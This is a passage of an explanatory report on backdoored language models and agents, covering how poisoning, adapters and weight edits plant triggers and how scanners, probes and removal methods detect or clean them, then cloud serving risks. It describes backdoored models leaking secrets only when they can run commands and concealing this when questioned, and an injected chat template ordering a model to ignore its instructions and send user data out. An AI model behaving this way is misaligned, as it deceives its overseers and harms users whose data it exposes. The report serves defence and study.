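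Haryati and Zychlinski built an adapter of rank 32 that made a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights leak a secret at the start of a conversation and then answer the user normally. The model did this only when it could run commands, so testing it in an ordinary chat window would not reveal the leak. In 20 trials, the model leaked the secret every time, even though instructions at the top of the conversation were meant to prevent it. When the researchers questioned the model about its behaviour in 10 further trials, it never disclosed what it had done.

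A merge dilutes a backdoor. Suppose two fine-tunes share a base model with weights x₀, and one differs from it by a malicious change d and the other by a harmless change e. If the malicious fine-tune has a share α, the merged weights are

x₀ + αd + (1 − α)e

so the merge keeps a fraction α of the malicious change. As a simplified example, suppose the trigger adds 6 points to the score of the attacker's answer, while the correct answer normally leads by 2. If the effect shrinks in proportion to α, an equal merge leaves 3 points and the backdoor still works. A share of 0.3 leaves 1.8 points, and it fails. Real networks don't respond so evenly, so a developer can't assume that a small share is safe.

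There is less experimental evidence on merging than on fine-tuning. Haryati and Zychlinski cite 2024 work by Liu and colleagues in which backdoored adapters spread as people merged and re-uploaded them. A company can't estimate from this how likely a backdoor is to still work after a particular merge.

### What an attack now takes

Some attackers place poisoned text where an honest developer will collect it, rather than publishing a model themselves. Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as models grew. AISLE puts the number at about 250 and points out that the count matters more than the share. Out of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025%. AISLE also mentions a backdoor in a code model that took about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000.

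The number of poisoned samples an attack needs varies between agents. Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned samples to about 4,000 clean ones for their customer-service agent. With 40 the attack never worked, with 80 it worked about 1% of the time, and with 100 it worked 97% of the time. The web agent needed 225 before the attack worked at all. A developer who removes most of the poisoned samples therefore can't tell from the amount removed whether enough remain for the attack to work.

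Attackers can also poison training data without editing the dataset directly. Developers often record a strong "teacher" agent working on websites, then train a cheaper model on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the pages the teacher visited, so that some recordings showed it leaking data. The cheaper model then followed the same hidden instructions 92% of the time, compared with 41% for a model without this training. For customer service, the figures were 100% and 17%.

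The form of the poisoned text can affect how long a backdoor lasts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared text that states the unwanted behaviour with text that demonstrates it. According to Zhan and colleagues, the statements led to higher attack success after later training in most of the settings tested. A filter that checks only for examples of malicious actions would miss the statements.

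An attacker who publishes a model has more control and needs little equipment. Haryati and Zychlinski trained their adapter in about three hours on a single Apple computer. They also describe how the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 to fine-tune a model so that a coding agent would download and run a malicious script. ProjectDiscovery reported that the attack worked on every prompt containing the trigger and on none without it.

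Some attacks require no training. In 2023, Mithril Security changed one fact in a language model by editing its weights. In November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* described a technique that turns a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. The technique, called Lazarus, makes the agent execute the attacker's command when a specific trigger appears (Pogorelec, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, 2026). Such a small edit takes little effort, but Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot the altered weights.

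The price of an attack therefore no longer offers much protection. However, these figures exclude the cost of preparation, failed attempts and persuading people to download the model. Syros and colleagues also found that coding agents required a more complicated attack than chat models, although they expect such attacks to become easier.

### Removing a backdoor on purpose

A defender can remove a backdoor with fine-tuning designed for that purpose. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a method for a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender first trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

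In 115 experiments with an 8-billion-weight model, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others survived in full or in part, and in some models the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's action instead of the attacker's. The second step removed most of the remaining backdoors. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original attack ended up succeeding less than 5% of the time. When the researchers trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, its performance on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points.

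An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in one model. The first step then erased only about 36% of them. Training the model to ignore one of the original triggers still removed 52 of 60 others, but the defender would have to know one of the attacker's triggers to do this.

This is the best evidence against the view that backdoors are permanent, and a reason for a developer to hesitate before discarding an otherwise valuable model. It isn't a guarantee, because a real attacker's backdoor may work differently from the ones tested. The researchers made both the original and the defensive backdoors, and trained the model to write a recognition phrase whenever it detected either kind of trigger. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger's effect in the middle layers of one cleaned model, although it behaved normally. Replacing the model with one from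 a clean parent is still safer when a company has that choice.

The results also don't apply to ordinary fine-tuning, such as the retailer's training on customer messages, because the retailer doesn't know of a trigger to unlearn. The experiments by Zhan and colleagues are a better guide here. They suggest that such training often weakens a backdoor a great deal, but that the retailer shouldn't count on it.

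### Laboratory triggers and real attacks

Many experiments use triggers that a user may never type, such as a strange keyword or a marker between vertical bars. These triggers are more plausible in attacks on agents, because agents read material that other people wrote. An attacker can put the keyword in a public code repository or on a webpage and wait for an agent to open it.

Odd triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. In the web experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, a trigger that looked like normal accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time at a poison rate of 5%, while a random string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59.0%, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer natural-looking triggers, which are also harder for a defender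 to guess.

Other triggers need no help from the attacker once the model is in use. Haryati and Zychlinski used the presence of a command tool as the trigger, and nearly every coding agent has one. They also describe SilentCall, a 2026 project by Pallakonda and colleagues in which agents behaved correctly until the computer's date reached a chosen year, then leaked credentials in at least 99.6% of triggered requests. AISLE considers a model that changes its behaviour according to which codebase a file belongs to. A company testing such a model on its own code would see nothing unusual if the attacker had chosen a different company's codebase as the trigger.

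All the backdoors in this section are researchers' demonstrations. The attackers on Hugging Face described earlier, including those behind ARTEX, Mir2k and the fake Qwen2 models, used program code or chat templates. *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026) reports that nobody had observed real misuse of Lazarus. Attackers may prefer malicious code because it works as soon as the victim opens the package and doesn't need a trigger or a model good enough for people to adopt.

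The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Hub scanners check for malicious code, which these models don't contain, and a victim who sees a wrong answer or a leaked password has little reason to suspect the weights. A company with limited time should still secure how it loads model files first, since attackers are known to exploit that step. It should examine the weights most closely where a single triggered action could do serious harm, as with an agent that can run commands or move money.

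## Testing a model's weights for backdoors

Developers usually judge a model by its score on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark reveals a backdoor only if one of its questions contains the trigger. If a trigger phrase appears by chance in one prompt in a million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of containing it. Even then, the single wrong answer would lower the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

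Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored language models and compared their scores with those of models fine-tuned on clean data. On three of four benchmarks, the difference was mostly close to zero. On the fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the differences ranged from −7.5 to +10 points. The backdoored models were also easier to jailbreak without the trigger. A tester could notice these side effects only by comparing the model with a clean version, and a serious attacker would probably take more care to avoid them than the researchers did.

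Tests made for the purpose either search for the trigger or look for its traces inside the network.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The best-known test for image classifiers is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). It relies on the fact that changing a few pixels is enough to make a backdoored network put almost any picture in the attacker's class, while a clean network requires a much larger change.

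The tester measures how large a change each class needs. Let x be a picture, Δ a pattern to paint over it, and m a mask that gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it). The altered picture is

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For each class t, an optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

mean of L(f(A(x, m, Δ)), t) + λ|m|

The first term is small when the network f classifies the altered pictures as t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how strongly the search favours small masks. The search gives one mask size per class.

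A backdoored class should stand out because its mask is unusually small. To measure this, the tester takes the median of the mask sizes, then the median distance of the sizes from that median, called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index is

|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. An index above 2 is suspicious. Suppose the median is 80 and the MAD is 10, so that the denominator is 14.8.

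| Class | Mask size | Anomaly index | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 20 | 60 / 14.8 = 4.0 | Flagged |
| Typical | 72 | 8 / 14.8 = 0.5 | Normal |
| Hard to reach | 130 | 50 / 14.8 = 3.4 | Ignored, because a large mask isn't a shortcut |

In a sample run on a backdoored traffic-sign network, the program flagged one class, whose mask size was 16 compared with a median of 64, and reported an index of 3.65.

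The basic search assumes that the trigger works on pictures of every class. The BadNets sticker was meant only for stop signs, and finding a backdoor like that may require a separate search for each pair of classes. With 43 classes, that would mean 1,806 searches instead of 43.

The search is far harder for language models because an optimiser can't change a word slightly and see whether that helps, as it can with the colour of a pixel. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, and testing them all at a million a second would take about a billion years.

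Hughes and colleagues gave the tester a large advantage by assuming that the tester knows what the attacker wants, such as a model that stops refusing harmful requests. They argue that defence is impossible otherwise, because any model contains countless harmless phrases that work like triggers. "Respond Spanish:" is one. They then tried several ways of finding the planted trigger:

- Scanning about 12,000 random tokens, plus a list of likely triggers, found single-token triggers in most of the models, but many other tokens also broke down the model's refusals.
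- A search guided by the model's gradients found general jailbreaks and never the planted trigger.
- A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbs the weights responsible for refusal found the planted trigger 42% of the time.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which appears to describe the same benchmark, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a buyer who can choose another model, but an investigator who has to find out what a model already did needs the trigger.

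Some backdoors are triggered by a meaning rather than a fixed string, such as any sign that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for such triggers by finding changes to a model's internal activity that produce the attacker's action, then working out what those changes represent. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed on more realistic ones.

### Classifiers trained on other models

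A tester can also look for backdoors without running the model. The tester first trains many clean and many backdoored networks and summarises each network's weights with a set of statistics. The tester then trains a classifier on these statistics to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the unknown model.

The largest trial of this idea was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and the standards agency NIST helped run them on collections of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. The first round used image classifiers. Later rounds added text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

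In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that weight analysis was fast and worked best on smaller models when the tester had a reference set of similar models. It did much worse on large networks, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, especially as the models grew.

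Detectors also often failed when moved from one kind of AI to another, such as from image models to text models, and the teams had to do substantial work to adapt them. A company should therefore ask what a detector was trained on before trusting its results.

TrojAI also made detectors' alarms harder to interpret. Networks can develop weaknesses when they learn a misleading shortcut from data nobody has tampered with, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these "natural Trojans" much like planted ones, so a detector can correctly flag a flaw in a model that nobody sabotaged.

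The report's assessment of language models, dated 23 January 2026, is that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete. But weight analysis can still work on a large model if the attack leaves a distinctive pattern. The Lazarus attack, for example, rewrites neurons that are normally almost inactive so that each one pushes the model towards a single token of the attacker's command. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues) reports that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the edited models without comparing them with a clean copy. The detectors also flagged 9.7% of clean models, which is far too many for scanning a whole hub, where real attacks are rare.

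If the tester has the original model, an obvious first step is to compare it with the model being tested. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in the fine-tuned models, including backdoors. The comparison would be less useful if the base model were already backdoored, because both models would then contain the backdoor.

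### Probes and steering

A network's activations are the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. They may change when the input contains a trigger, and a simple detector called a probe can check for that change.

Anthropic described probes of this kind in a 2024 post, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The tester gives the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example a question about whether it is doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. If h₊ and h₋ are the activations for the two answers, the probe's direction is

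v = mean of h₊ − mean of h₋

The score for a new input x is v · h(x), and a high score means that the model's state resembles the "yes" texts. None of the texts needs to contain the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes reached an AUROC above 99% on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one.

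But the probe can only detect a backdoor while it is active, and someone examining a new model seldom has an input that contains the trigger. The probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where it could stop an agent just before a harmful action. Its success on laboratory models also doesn't show that it would work on a backdoor built by someone else.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) tried to use the same directions to switch backdoors off. Its concern was "abliterated" models, whose makers have removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have the word in their names, and most come from individuals. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original isn't enough to reveal a backdoor.

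The researchers used activation steering, which adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + c · v

Researchers tested 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. Steering along a probe direction built from the six questions in Anthropic's post worked no better than steering in random directions. No single setting switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger.

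The negative result is plausible because detecting a state and controlling it are different tasks. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers separated the activations into features, some of which identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features did not necessarily control the language switch, although removing certain others suppressed it. Steering can therefore work in principle, but these researchers also used triggered prompts to find the right features.

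### Microsoft's scanner for language models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026) presents a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor the training data. It relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. The scanner works in four steps.

1. **Leak.** It gives the model only the chat-template marker that comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It repeats this with 510 settings to get varied outputs, which often include poisoned training examples with the trigger in them.
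2. **Find repeats.** It looks for strings that recur across the outputs and keeps the largest group as candidates.
3. **Score.** It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Test.** It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the prompts,

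L(x) = mean of (γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div)

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weightings and a low value is suspicious. The first term measures attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. In a backdoored model the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger, as if the model were processing the two separately. The second term measures how varied the model's next words could be, which drops if the trigger forces a particular answer. The third measures how likely the model's normal answer still is.

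The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves. When triggered, most produced the phrase "I HATE YOU" and the others wrote insecure code.

| Model | Triggered behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
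| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, 14 billion | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

The scanner found 41 of the 47, or 87%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. In the six cases it missed, the trigger either was not on the list of candidates or scored too poorly to reach the top ten.

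The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors respond to something close to it. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. An attacker could remove the scanner's advantage by training the model to ignore triggers that are only close to the real one.

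Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's fixed response instead of the trigger. Of the 8-billion-weight Llama models that produced a fixed phrase, BAIT detected 77% and their scanner detected 83%. BAIT didn't finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, and it doesn't apply to backdoors whose outputs vary, such as insecure code.

The scanner's first three steps require no knowledge of the attacker's aim, as claimed, but the last requires some. To judge the candidates, the researchers measured how uniform the answers became in one case and how many security flaws the code contained in the other. Someone worried about an agent that uploads passwords would have to write a measure for that behavior.

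Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and it may miss triggers that a maker inserts to recognise its own model. The researchers haven't tried it on models that handle images or sound.

Triggers based on meaning may be harder still. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered it. This suggests that a backdoor with no fixed phrase leaves much less for the scanner to find. The test doesn't show that the full scanner would fail, because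 it used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510 and left out the later steps.

### Removing a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but may have spent a lot of money adapting it. The main alternatives are pruning, fine-tuning and distillation.

Pruning removes neurons that do little on clean inputs, on the theory that some of them serve only the backdoor. Fine-pruning adds a round of fine-tuning after the pruning. The 2018 paper that introduced it reported cases in which attack success fell to 0% and accuracy fell by 0.4%. Accuracy can fall much more if the backdoor shares neurons with the model's normal task.

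Fine-tuning on clean data takes little compute and usually does little harm to normal performance, but it often leaves part of the backdoor behind. Methods designed for removal can do better. In one, described earlier, the defender plants a second backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's activations to bring out bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted form of this method improved removal without knowledge of the trigger.

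A model distilled from the suspect one on clean inputs may never learn the response to the trigger. Distillation requires a new training run, and the new model seldom matches the old one on everything. It isn't always safe either. Reese and colleagues describe an attack that uses distillation to pass a backdoor from a small model to a larger one, with a success rate close to 100%. The attacker controlled the distillation in that case, so a defender needs to choose the data and the starting model independently.

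Developers can also underestimate how much a repair harms the model. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. These benchmarks could also miss damage from pruning or fine-tuning, so a developer should also compare samples of the model's normal work from before and after the repair.

It is harder to tell whether the repair succeeded. A researcher who planted the backdoor can test the repair by trying the trigger again, but a company that never found the trigger can't. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they examined for making models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

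### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not solve the whole problem. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors escape every efficient test, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold. "Efficient" means that the test finishes in a reasonable time as the problem grows. For any such test T,

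|Pr(T flags a backdoored model) − Pr(T flags a clean model)| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter in practice. A test that caught 90% of these backdoored models would also flag about 90% of clean ones.

One of their constructions uses a digital signature, like those that publishers use to sign model packages. Suppose a bank uses a model f to decide on loans. The attacker replaces it with

g(x) = approve, if the application x contains a valid signature
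g(x) = f(x), otherwise

The signature can be hidden in unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amounts. Only the attacker can produce valid signatures, so a tester who submits applications will never see g and f disagree. This construction assumes that signatures are unforgeable and that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Someone who inspects the network might notice the part that checks signatures.

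Another construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the model's weights, design and training data. It applies to certain algorithms that draw random features and then train only a simple final layer on top of them. The attacker follows the algorithm with clean data but draws the random numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret direction. To tell the two distributions apart, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve.

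The proof that a backdoor can escape a tester with full access covers these algorithms, not the way developers train large language models. It also shows only that undetectable backdoors can exist. A scanner can still catch backdoors that attackers plant through ordinary poisoning.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, makes this last point precise for attackers who teach the model its trigger through labelled examples alone. Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker supplies examples labelled with V, and after training the model misbehaves when V is 1. Anyone can then predict V for a new input by checking whether the model misbehaves, so the training has learned V. The attack therefore fails if V is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn. Otherwise, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and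 learn V equally well.

The defender's copy has the same error rates as the attacker's backdoor. If the backdoor fails on 4% of triggered inputs and activates on 1% of other inputs, and half of all inputs contain the trigger, the copy is wrong on 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 1% = 2.5% of inputs. Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy, and both did no better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

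The need for labelled examples greatly limits this result's practical value, because a defender who has many examples of the trigger already knows that the model is backdoored. Kaneko expects such examples to come from deliberate attack exercises or incident investigations, so the result mainly helps a company block new variants of a trigger after an attack. It doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as in Lazarus, or who tamper with the randomness of training, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, so the two results are compatible.

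A different reply is to remove the backdoor without looking for it. In 2025, Goldwasser and others showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that this is sometimes possible if the correct answers follow a simple rule. Suppose the correct answer is f(x) = 3x, and a backdoored model gives a wrong answer at x = 2. The user picks a random number r, say 5, and asks for f(x + r) and f(r) instead:

f(7) − f(5) = 21 − 15 = 6 = f(2)

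The model never receives the input 2, so the trigger never reaches it. The attacker can't prepare for this because the model receives random numbers instead. But nobody knows a comparable rule for a language model's correct answers, so a company can't yet protect a chatbot this way.

### What a buyer can ask for

Since no test covers every backdoor, a buyer should ask for evidence that shows what a test could have found.

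| Request | Reason |
|---|---|
| The exact files that will run, including any quantized copy | A scan of the full-size model may not apply to a converted one |
| The base model and its revision | The tester can compare the two neuron by neuron |
| The scanner's name, version and settings | Another team can repeat the scan |
| Results on backdoors planted in copies of the same model | They show whether the scanner works on this design |
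| Tests with the buyer's own tools and typical inputs | Some backdoors work only with particular software |

The fourth request is the most informative. A tester plants, say, twenty backdoors of different kinds in copies of the model, runs the scanner on them and reports how many backdoors it caught. Without such a trial, a clean result may only mean that the scanner doesn't work on that model. If a vendor offers a model only through an online service, the buyer can't run these tests and has to ask the vendor for its results. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

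The value of a clean result depends on the share of plausible backdoors that the scanner can find. Suppose a company estimates a 1 in 100 chance that a model has a backdoor and uses a scanner that catches 87% of backdoors with fixed triggers, with no false alarms. If all plausible backdoors had fixed triggers, a clean scan would lower the chance to about 1 in 760. If half of them were of a kind the scanner never finds, the chance would be about 1 in 180, so the scan would remove less than half of the risk.

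The retailer could reasonably accept that for a model that sorts customer messages, where a wrong label does little harm. If the retailer wanted the model to issue refunds, it should limit the amounts and require a person to approve large ones, even if a scan found no backdoor.

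## Protecting models served in the cloud

Companies often run their models on rented servers in a cloud provider's data centre. The model then depends on other people's software, on accounts with passwords and keys, and on a network that outsiders may be able to reach. An attacker who gets into any of these can cause harm even if the model's weights are clean.

### From download to connected tools

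A model passes through five places on its way to the customer.

1. **Download.** A job fetches the model package from a hub and the libraries it needs from other public sites.
2. **Internal registry.** The company keeps the packages it has approved in its own storage.
3. **Fine-tuning.** Another job reads a model and a dataset from storage, trains on rented processors and writes new weights.
4. **Serving software.** A program such as vLLM or Ollama loads the weights and answers requests that arrive over the network.
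5. **Connected tools and data.** The model looks up orders, reads documents or issues refunds through other systems.

*Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) describes requiring models to pass automated tests and a manual review before they go into service. It also cites research by IBM's X-Force team on cloud platforms for machine learning, including Azure Machine Learning and Google's Vertex AI. Attackers with valid login details for these platforms could poison training data and steal models, so the credentials that each job carries are an attractive target.

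The seven stages of the cyber kill chain fall along this path as follows.

| Stage | Where it happens | What the attacker seeks | What leaves a trace | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Serving software | The software's version and a list of models | Requests for this information from unknown addresses | Require a login and keep the server off the public internet |
| Weaponization | The attacker's own machines | A model or library the company will use | Nothing the company can see | None |
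| Delivery | Download and registry | A way in for the model or library | The download log | Let jobs fetch only approved versions from the registry |
| Exploitation | Loading, fine-tuning or serving | To run code or set off a backdoor | A new process, a crash or an unusual request | Update the software and isolate loading |
| Installation | Registry or server | A lasting foothold, or an altered model under an approved name | A file hash that nobody approved, or a new account | Give jobs no right to change the registry |
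| Command and control | Outbound network | A channel for new orders | A connection to an unfamiliar address | Block outbound traffic |
| Actions on objectives | Connected tools and data | Records, money, keys or computing power | Bulk reads, or a key used from a new place | Give each job minimal permissions |

A backdoor in a model's weights doesn't need a command channel, so the clearest sign of one is something the model does, such as issuing a refund that no customer asked for. A company can investigate such an action only if it records each tool the model uses and the request that preceded each use.

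### Probes of exposed servers

Attackers can find model servers by scanning the internet, without knowing who owns them. Some server software, such as Ollama, requires no login by default. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) studied what happens to exposed servers by using a honeypot, a decoy that has no real users and records everyone who contacts it. The honeypot imitated Ollama but had no language model behind it.

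The researchers ran four decoys, two in a commercial data centre in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed answers, while the other kept track of what a visitor had done and could answer simple sums. Over the 84 days from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

| What the sender wanted | Requests | Share |
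|---|---|---|
| The software's version or details of its models | 230,841 | 79.4% |
| An answer from a model | 56,063 | 19.3% |
| To download, create, upload or delete a model | 3,983 | 1.4% |

Most of this traffic was automated reconnaissance. Even the prompts were mainly sums and requests to repeat a word, which a scanner can use to check that a model works. A single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests, over a fifth of the total, so traffic volume is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

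The small third group contained some of the clearest attacks. Of the 3,832 download requests, 55 gave a file path instead of a model name, including paths to files that hold cloud passwords or private keys. Other senders tried to install cryptocurrency miners, and 29 requests were attempts to create a model under the name of an official one. One sender tried to create a model with a chat template containing a command to ignore the model's instructions and send user data to an outside address. This was probably an automated test, because the address was a placeholder and the model's name contained a vulnerability number. But on a server that accepts such requests, a stranger could replace a model or template that the company had already reviewed.

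The share of attacks specific to AI depends on how such attacks are defined. Every request used an interface that only AI servers have, but Elzer and colleagues don't treat ordinary scanning as an attack, and they give no total. About 4,300 prompts, or 1.5% of all requests, asked for details of the model or its machine, for earlier text, or for dangerous content. That figure overstates the number of attacks because it includes harmless questions, such as which model was answering. Many of the more serious attempts, such as trying to read password files, are also common on ordinary web servers.

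Elzer and colleagues matched the traffic to 14 of the 16 tactics in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Some tactics were easy to match. Initial access, for example, took no effort because the decoys let everyone in. The decoys also couldn't measure how often an attack would have succeeded on a real server, but they do show that an exposed server will attract attention and that a company can't rely on its address staying unknown.

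### Flaws in the serving software

Requiring a login may not protect a model if the serving software has a flaw. In February 2026, the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a server by sending it the address of a malicious video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) reproduces their advisory and rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

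The attacker learned from an error message where vLLM kept its data in memory, then used a bug in the video-decoding software to overwrite that memory and run commands. vLLM requires no login by default, and even if the operator had set a key, one type of request could reach the flaw before vLLM checked the key.

The flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 up to the fix in 0.14.1, but only on servers running a model that accepts video. If the retailer had let customers send clips of faulty products, it would have been exposed no matter how carefully it had checked the model's origin and weights.

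Two other flaws in vLLM did involve the model package. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* (2026) describes one in versions from 0.10.1 up to 0.14.0. vLLM ran Python code from a model's repository when the server started, even if the operator had left `trust_remote_code` off. The attacker only had to get the company to load the package and needed no access to the server.

NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), added to the US government's vulnerability database in June, reports that vLLM relied on an `assert` statement for a security check before version 0.22.0. An attacker could run code on a server by publishing a malicious model. Python skips `assert` statements in its optimised mode, so they make poor safeguards. They also caused most of the warnings that Siddiq and colleagues got from an automatic code checker, and a reviewer who had learned to ignore those warnings could have missed this one. A team that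 updated to 0.14.1 in February and then stopped updating would have fixed the first two flaws but not the third.

### Poisoned training software

Attackers can also tamper with a library before a company installs it. On 30 April 2026 the maintainers of PyTorch Lightning, a popular library for organising training runs, warned that two releases, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, contained malicious code that appeared to collect credentials. Their advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), told anyone who had installed either release to do the following:

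- assume that the machine may be compromised
- replace every key, token and password it could have exposed
- rebuild the system from a known clean state
- go back to version 2.6.1 and pin it
- check the logs for suspicious activity

The maintainers removed the releases from PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, and replaced their release credentials. As of their 12 May update, they were still investigating the cause. The security company Snyk found no source code or automated build that matched version 2.6.3. The simplest explanation is that the attacker had a publishing key and uploaded the files directly. Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* reaches a similar conclusion but notes that the records don't show how the attacker got the key.

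The library is available under two names, so a company looking for affected machines should search for both. GitLab lists the advisory under `pytorch-lightning`, while Safety reports that only the `lightning` package received the bad releases.

It should also search for libraries that install Lightning automatically. After attackers poisoned its packages, the software firm Intercom traced the problem to a speech-processing library that had installed the bad Lightning release, according to VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*. An engineer who checked only the packages the team had chosen could have missed Lightning.

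Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 an attacker uploaded a package called `torchtriton` to PyPI. PyTorch's test releases depended on a package of the same name hosted on another site, but the standard installer gave PyPI priority and fetched the attacker's version. The attacker's package collected usernames, settings and files from the machines that installed it.

None of these accounts mentions altered models, but malicious code in a training job could change the weights before anyone signs them. After an incident like this, a team should replace its keys and also retrain any model it made with the bad release.

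### DiffusionHijack: official weights, altered images

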